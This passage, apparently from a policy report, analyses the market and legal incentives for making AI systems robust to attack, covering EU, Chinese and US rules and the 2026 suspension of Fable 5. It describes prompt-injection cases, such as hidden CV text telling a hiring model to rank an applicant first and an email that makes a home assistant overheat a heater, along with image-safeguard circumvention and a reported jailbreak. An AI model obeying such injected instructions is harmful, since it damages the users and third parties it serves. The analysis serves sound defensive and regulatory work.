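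Ramp also has figures for individual models, from a sample that leans towards technology companies. In its first month back on sale, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent on its models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 percent of the tokens bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of spending on its models. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 still made up about 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's models.

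Most observers blame Fable 5's weak adoption on its price, which was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Nusca's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came close to its performance at half the price, and that OpenAI had just cut Sol to $4 and $20. Some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company-wide default. Investors quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* said older models could do most everyday work, and the article treats political uncertainty after the suspension as a secondary factor. Kitson reports that Ramp's economist also pointed to Anthropic's data storage rules.

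None of this measures what customers think of robustness, because Fable 5 also differed from its rivals in price, ability, filters, storage rules and the chance of another suspension. It wasn't Anthropic's most robust model either. On Gray Swan's September prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded slightly more often against Fable 5 than against the cheaper Opus 5. Anthropic leads in both published resistance to prompt injection and business customers, but its lead in customers has other causes too. Kharazian credits strong coding tools and popular agents, and he sees SpaceXAI, the fastest-growing supplier in October, taking the same approach.

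The figures for customer-service departments are the most relevant to the retailer. Their share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because companies were launching chatbots. These chatbots deal with strangers, so they need robustness more than most AI products do. Kharazian expects the departments to choose cheaper, faster models. A cheap model can be robust, as Claude Haiku 5.5 shows, but a buyer who compares only price and speed won't know whether the model it bought is robust.

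### Buyers who acted on a safeguard

Some large companies responded to a safeguard by moving away from it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. The aim was to catch misuse that only shows up across several sessions or accounts, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into harmless-looking requests, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time may pass them all.

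To business customers, Anthropic's 30-day data policy meant that a supplier held copies of their confidential work. Microsoft restricted its employees' access to Anthropic's Fable within days, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps* (2026). Nvidia, Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and the drug maker Novo Nordisk were also limiting its use by mid-September, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026). OpenAI had announced in August that it could serve customers without keeping their data. Anthropic named its own data policy as a risk to its business.

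Anthropic began relaxing its data retention policy in November, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but on their own servers. Automated checks look for signs of cyberattacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic, which can't see the underlying data. More than 100 customers helped design the system. The new arrangement probably makes it harder for Anthropic to spot an attacker who spreads the work over accounts at several companies.

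This is the clearest evidence that business buyers respond to safeguards, and it suggests that their response depends on whom a safeguard protects. Storing logs mainly protected other people from customers who misused the model, while the customers bore the risk of a leak. A defence against prompt injection protects the customer's own emails and money, so the same buyers have a good reason to want it. They can also recognise it more easily than consumers can, because they can test a product before signing a contract or ask for the supplier's results. The spending data don't show whether they do either, or whether the results change which product they buy.

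### The missing experiment

No published study isolates the effect of robustness on what customers do. To measure it, a researcher would have to give two groups versions of the same assistant with the same price and false refusal rate but different attack success rates, then compare how many people in each group kept using it. If the researcher didn't tell people which version they had, most would never encounter an attack, so the two groups would have nearly the same experience. If she did tell them, she would be measuring the effect of the announcement, which a company could make without making its product more robust.

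A company's own trials tend to undervalue robustness. Suppose the retailer gives half its customers a strict filter and half a loose one for a month, then compares sales. Any sales lost to false refusals will show up in the strict group within days. The loose group's extra successful attacks may be a few false refunds, which appear in another department's accounts, or one phishing victim who never connects the loss with the shop. The loose filter will therefore tend to look better in the trial, even if a serious leak is likely within two years. The retailer can use the trial to measure the sales lost to false refusals, but it has to estimate the value of the protection from attack tests and the size of the possible losses.

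## What do laws and regulators ask for?

The retailer's trial misses most of the harm to other people. Laws can correct this by making a company pay for that harm or show how it tried to prevent it. Some laws require a result, such as a system that resists attack. Others require a process, such as testing a model and recording what happened. A few require only honest statements about the product. A company can tell when it has done enough to meet a process rule, but it may learn that it fell short of a result rule only when somebody attacks the product successfully.

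The European Union's AI Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. The retailer's supplier is the provider of the model, but the retailer is probably the provider of the assistant, because it builds the assistant on that model and gives it the shop's name.

Few of the Act's duties apply to that assistant. The Act doesn't treat answering emails and paying small refunds as high-risk, so the retailer mainly has to make clear that customers are talking to a machine. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, matters more. It requires security appropriate to the risk and lets a company weigh the cost of a measure, among other factors. A company that breaches that duty can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

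### High-risk systems in the EU

Suppose the retailer also buys a tool that ranks job applications. One applicant adds a line to her CV telling the model to put her first. The line is in white text on a white background, so the recruiter can't see it, but the model still reads it.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the tool's provider to guard against this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.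 The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but the applicant's hidden line almost certainly falls under the general rule on third parties exploiting vulnerabilities.

The wording is less clear about the tool's own users. A recruiter who tricks the tool into revealing another department's files has permission to use it, so a court might not call her an unauthorised third party. Another paragraph of the article may cover this case, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people.

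From 2 December 2027, the rules will cover high-risk uses of AI in areas including employment, biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the date as 2 August 2028. An AI feature that only makes such a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

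Both dates are later than those the Act first set. They come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which applies from 27 July 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to technical standards that weren't ready.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an attack success rate, number of attempts or test method, so a company would normally look for a harmonised standard, a technical document from the European standards bodies that the European Commission has checked against the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission accepts it and the EU's Official Journal lists it. Authorities then start by assuming that a company following the standard complies. This is the closest the Act comes to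 a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company that took stated precautions.

No such standard yet covers attacks on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to speed up the work and have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a security objective. On 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, it reached the stage at which national bodies comment, and its publication is listed for 12 January 2027. Even if it is published on time, providers of hiring tools will have less than eleven months to use it, and the Commission's review will take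 up part of that time.

Until then, a provider has to build its own case. For a hiring tool, it can usually do the assessment itself, but it must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months. If an authority gives reasons for asking, the provider must demonstrate that the tool complies. A dated threat model, the results of adaptive attacks and a list of what changed afterwards would help. A provider that learns its tool doesn't comply must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. The retailer, which only uses the hiring tool, has to follow the instructions and monitor the tool.

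Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products and software, a high-risk AI system that meets the law's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those of Article 15, as far as its official declaration covers them. The law's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for hiring tools take effect. Makers must provide security updates and, since September 2026, must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

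One of its requirements is that a product reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is awkward for language models, because it is well known that attackers can sometimes fool them through the text they read. A maker would probably have to argue from its risk assessment that nobody can exploit the weakness in this product, for example because the model has no tool that could do damage. That argument is much easier to make for a contained system like the retailer's refund form than for one that relies on a filter.

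A provider that breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's rules on fines, the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €3 billion could therefore be fined up to €90 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million up to €120,000.

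### The ban on intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. The ban followed a scandal over images from xAI's chatbot, Grok. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

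The obvious targets are apps whose purpose is to undress people in photos. But Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the ban also reaches providers of general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards. A provider breaks the rule if both of these are true:

- The system's design, training or features make the prohibited output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", without significant technical modification.
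- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and that correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

Someone who just uses an AI system breaks the rule only if they use it to make such material. An employee who draws lamps with a badly protected image generator has not broken the rule, though the generator's provider may have. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from this one.

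The European Union's amending regulation makes resistance to attack part of the test for whether a company may offer a product. Its official explanation includes "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" among the misuse that safeguards must withstand, so a provider can't defend itself by showing only that its safeguards stop direct requests.

### Showing that safeguards are adequate

According to the same explanation, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. None is compulsory, and the regulation sets no success rate.

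Suppose a team is about to launch a photo editor that lets customers upload a picture and ask for a red coat or a different background. The team first needs to know whether the model could make prohibited images without safeguards. If it could, such images are foreseeable, since apps that make them are common. The team can test the model on photos of adult volunteers who have agreed to the test.

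It then attacks the finished product, with the safeguards on and off. The table shows hypothetical results for 300 methods that the testers tried ten times each.

| Kind of method | Attempts | Prohibited images, safeguards off | Prohibited images, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Rewording and translation | 1,000 | 600 | 1 |
| Series of small edits | 1,000 | 300 | 5 |
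| Total | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) | 6 (0.2%) |

Even after a fall from 60 to 0.2 percent, the product would be hard to defend if all five images in the third row came from one method that worked in five of its ten tries. An inspector who learned that method could reproduce the prohibited image within a few minutes. The team should therefore report results for each method and block this one before launch.

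Ten failed tries are also weak evidence that an attack method doesn't work. A method that works a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time, so a team testing 300 methods is likely to miss some that work. The team should run many more attempts with the methods that came closest, and let some testers adapt their attacks to the safeguards.

Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder because in many places making it is a crime, even for a tester. The amending regulation allows red-teaming to check compliance with the ban, but only where national law permits it. Before any such test, the team needs legal advice on the law of the country where the test will run. The team can still check whether the filters stop a request before the model generates an image, and whether the training data contained such images.

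The team should also record what comparable products do, because the test refers to the state of the art. Paul, Weiss advises providers to prioritise filtering training data and using classifiers on requests and outputs. An image generator that lacks these would be hard to defend as state of the art. Safeguards that are adequate now may stop being adequate as competitors improve.

After launch, the provider needs a way for people to report images, a person who can act on the reports and a record of how quickly it fixed each weakness. It can add each reported method to its tests and rerun them after every update. A company that runs the tool on its own servers can do all of this, but one that lets people download the model can't repair the copies they already have. Under the regulation, the right correction depends on how the provider releases the system.

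Prevention is harder for downloadable models. If a user can remove a separate filter by deleting a line of code, that is hardly a "significant technical modification". Developers of open-weight image models will probably have to rely on safeguards inside the model, such as choosing training data so that it can't make the images. It is less clear how the rule treats someone who retrains such a model to make them.

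The ban also has limits that help a team reduce false refusals. It doesn't cover cartoons, realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or clothes try-on tools that don't expose them. It also allows medical images, subject to conditions on consent. A general photo editor can refuse anything close to nudity, but a swimwear shop needs a more precise filter to keep its try-on feature working.

It is still somewhat unclear how effective the safeguards must be. The binding article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, while under the explanation it is enough to reduce its likelihood sufficiently. Such explanations guide courts but can't override the article. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, a careful team will follow the stricter wording.

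Another rule for image generators requires providers to mark AI-made images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, considering the cost and the state of the art. According to Jarovsky, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Providers can follow a voluntary code that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed as an adequate way to comply, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. The ban on intimate images doesn't mention cost, though a court could consider it in deciding what is "reasonable".

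### Damage that a hacker causes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether installed or used online. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, foreseeable use, how any ability to keep learning affects the product, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. An AI product can therefore be defective because it is too easy to attack.

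Suppose a company sells a heater with an AI assistant that reads its owner's email. A hacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant turns the heater to full power, starting a fire that destroys €40,000 of furniture. Under the directive, if the assistant was defective, the company owes the owner the full €40,000 even though the hacker contributed to the damage. The company can try to recover the money from the hacker. A court may reduce the amount if the owner was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning. The supplier of the model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

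Much of the harm from prompt injection falls outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A customer who loses €2,000 to a phishing message from a retailer's assistant, or whose home address leaks, would have to rely on privacy law, contract law or her country's general rules on negligence.

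Under the directive, a court also presumes that a product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore lead to a fine and make it easier for victims to win their claims. Compliance doesn't prove that a product wasn't defective, since it can meet every written requirement and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

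A maker isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence will rarely help against claims over well-known attacks such as prompt injection. A company also can't defend itself by showing that the product was safe when sold if it controlled the updates and failed to supply one needed for safety. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation.

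### Two numerical limits in China

China's rules set numerical thresholds, while European law requires what is "appropriate". The national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from 2024. It requires a service to maintain two sets of test questions, at least 500 it should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

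A company can't pass by refusing everything. If the testers counted errors this way, the retailer's imaginary filter would fail at all three settings. The loose and medium settings miss too many attacks, and the strict one blocks too many harmless messages, so the company would need a better filter.

The limits are easy to check but imprecise. With 300 questions, a service may make 15 mistakes of each kind. A service with a true error rate of 7 percent would pass by luck about one time in ten. The test is also a weak measure of resistance to attack, because a company can prepare for a bank of questions and nobody has to adapt an attack to the company's defences.

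Some of the content a service must refuse is political. The standard's list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", so a high refusal rate can reflect censorship as well as protection from harm. The standard is formally voluntary, but authorities use it to judge services that could influence public opinion, which must pass a security assessment and register before they can launch to the public.

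### Testing and reporting for the most capable models

Lawmakers have mostly required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to follow a process. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the tests. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

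These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The code requires safety measures that are robust enough against attacks, including jailbreaks, and takes account of how the developer releases the model.

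There is a good argument for requiring a process rather than a particular result. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a law that allowed only models without one would have kept all of those systems off the market. A company could satisfy a process rule with easy tests, but the words "state of the art" limit this. Researchers have shown that tests using a fixed list of old attacks poorly predict how a model will do against adaptive attacks, so a developer that ran only such tests would struggle to defend its method.

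Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

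New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour limit for reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

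The companies largely decide how much robustness is enough, because they write the frameworks that the states then enforce. A developer takes more legal risk by promising a specific attack success rate than by promising "appropriate safeguards". An outside audit can show that a developer kept its promises, but it won't necessarily make those promises stricter.

The fines are also small. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3 percent. Most jailbreaks, such as one that makes a chatbot insult customers, wouldn't trigger these laws. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in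 a single incident.

The federal government has no general law on robustness. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the order sets no fine for refusing. In the same month, a separate order under export-control powers led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider those powers as well as the framework.

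### Protection for companies that look for flaws

Testing can create legal risk. If the retailer's red team writes a report about a serious flaw and the retailer fixes it slowly, a victim's lawyer may use the report as proof that the retailer knew about the flaw. A company that fears this may prefer not to test.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing a system in order to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming. It also has a defence if it finds the violation in an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework isn't enough if the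 company didn't find the violation.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. Violations that continue can cost up to $40,000 a day.

The defence has limited value. A company whose chatbot encourages self-harm after a jailbreak didn't build it for that purpose, so it probably hasn't broken the law and wouldn't need the defence. The Act also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, so the retailer would gain little extra legal protection in Texas from hardening its assistant. The main benefit to companies is that testing won't make their legal position worse, at least in a case brought by the state.

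Under the EU's product liability rules, by contrast, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of a flaw, because liability doesn't depend on what it knew. Finding and fixing the flaw first is the safer course for a company selling in Europe, even though a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a red-team report. If the company refuses, the court can presume a defect.

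### Telling buyers the truth

Some rules require honest information about a system's robustness without setting a minimum level. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that buyers can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. From December 2027, a retailer choosing between two hiring tools should be able to compare their instructions. This would reduce the "market for lemons" problem for business buyers, though job applicants still won't see the figures.

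How useful the figures are will depend on the tests behind them. In coding tasks, the stronger of two attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 about six times as often as the weaker one, and a provider with such results could truthfully publish only the lower rate. The article doesn't specify which attacker to test against or how many attempts to allow. A buyer should ask which attacker was used, how many attempts it had, and when the test was run.

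California bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about any product. A company that advertises an assistant as "immune to prompt injection" therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by describing its tests instead.

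### The rules by product

The table lists the main robustness rules for four kinds of product. Where it gives both a sum and a percentage, the percentage is of yearly worldwide turnover, and the higher amount applies to large companies.

| Product | Rule | Applies from | What counts as enough | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The safety people are entitled to expect, even under attack | Full compensation, no upper limit |
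| General chatbot | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden test questions and at most 5% of permitted ones | No launch |
| Image generator | EU ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Reasonable and adequate safeguards, with reported misuse corrected | €35 million or 7% |
| Image generator | EU rule on marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Marks as robust as is technically feasible | €15 million or 3% |
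| Hiring tool | AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | 2 December 2027 | An appropriate level of robustness, tested and stated in the instructions | €15 million or 3% |
| Frontier model | AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Documented adversarial testing and action on the risks found | €15 million or 3% |
| Frontier model | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | 2026 in California, 2027 in the others | A published framework that the company follows, plus outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |

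## Does investment in robustness change how regulators treat a company?

These laws set maximum penalties. Officials decide whether to act, how long to keep a product off the market and how much of the maximum to demand. Hardening could therefore help a company by preventing an intervention, shortening one or lowering the penalty. To test any of these effects properly, a researcher would need two companies with equally capable products, different levels of robustness and the same regulator. No clean pair exists. The most informative case is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026.

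### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

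*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic they had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it during a White House call about something else. Officials asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models.

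| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A Commerce Department letter imposes export controls, and by about 10 pm both models are offline |
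| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such a letter on an AI model unprecedented. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens inside the country, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

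Unlike an ordinary export licence application, this letter did not go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter also set no published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.

A retailer whose assistant ran on Fable 5 lost access to the model that evening, no matter how well the retailer had hardened its own product. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a retailer that had already tested its assistant on one of them could switch.

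### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic said the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few vulnerabilities, all minor and already known, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year. The company argued that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, and that a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

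Administration officials described a more serious flaw. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Another said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Officials also rejected the comparison with weaker models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they thought rival models posed less risk because none had reached Mythos's level.

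Outsiders who had seen the research mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, found some valid results but no unique capabilities that justified the reaction. Moussouris, who has advised on an international agreement to control exports of such technology, told CyberScoop that the restrictions were "heavy handed". The officials' stronger claims came from unnamed sources, and nobody has published evidence for those claims.

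The administration had a better argument about the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only Fable 5's safeguards separated the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if people could easily jailbreak those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks that would prompt a government to act on any other technology. On this view, a harmless bypass still matters because a more skilled attacker might extend it. Anthropic replied that its wide safety margin makes this unlikely.

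The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic did when officials called. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in the first call and only demanded that the company take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be largely true. Security experts told the Financial Times that a fix would take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, so it could only choose whether to withdraw the model, and it didn't do so voluntarily.

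### Strong safeguards did not prevent the action

The government acted against Fable 5 three days after launch, although its own testers apparently rated the product highly. The Irish Times reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before the release. Anthropic says the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though the company had an obvious interest in reporting that verdict.

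Strong safeguards can still leave too much risk if the model behind them is dangerous enough. Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. CAISI could have considered the safeguards excellent and still found the remaining risk unacceptable. But companies can't design to an acceptable level of remaining risk, because nobody has said how much the government would accept.

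Robustness may also have had little to do with the decision. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the cause as hotly debated, and there are at least two rival explanations:

- Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over this issue a couple of weeks before the order. Anthropic says it cut off the company's access promptly when asked.
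- Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The White House denies any connection, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked the two disputes in public.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, better safeguards on Fable 5 might have made no difference.

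The safeguards may still have helped Anthropic in its dealings with government. The company had judged the underlying model too dangerous to release without them, so there might otherwise have been no public launch. Fable 5 has been on sale since 1 July, and any government intervention that its safeguards have prevented since then would leave no record.

The nearest comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI said the series had its most robust safeguards to date, but on 26 June it limited the release to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The request was reportedly due to concern about the model's hacking abilities, and the newsletter mentions no bypass like Amazon's. CAISI ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions and launched the series publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026)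 described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said companies need no permission.

Both developers therefore waited about two weeks, although only one had a known bypass. This suggests the government was responding more to the model's abilities than to any weakness in its safeguards. The wait probably hurt OpenAI much less, because it delayed a product that few customers were using yet.

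### A better safeguard was part of ending it

The case that robustness shortened the suspension is stronger. A US official told the Financial Times in the first days that patching the jailbreak could resolve the dispute. Anthropic then trained the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also wrongly refuses more everyday coding requests. The government then lifted the controls.

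Anthropic probably managed this in under three weeks only because it already had the staff, training data and software for building classifiers. A company that buys all its protection from a supplier would have had to wait for that supplier. So past spending on robustness may help a company after an intervention even if it didn't prevent the intervention.

The settlement covered more than the classifier. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research and give officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also began working with other companies on a common scale for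 rating jailbreaks.

Two other details suggest that robustness was not the only thing that mattered. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it came back first because the government could limit it to US organisations it trusted. Gold reports that by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended, Trump had told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. One source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that the answer might simply be a change of attitude at the company.

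The fix was probably necessary, since officials had asked for it, but it is impossible to say whether it would have been enough without the promises and the warmer relations. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the fix added very little security. A company under this kind of pressure will tend to repair the flaw that officials know about, which may not be its most serious one.

The settlement was also conditional, with Lutnick reserving the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The Center for American Progress considers the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. This arrangement rewards frontier developers for contacting officials early at least as much as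 for making their models more robust.

Officials might judge robustness more consistently if they had regular data about it. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, notes that Trump's January 2025 rollback of Biden-era policy discarded a plan for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-team results.

### What the suspension cost

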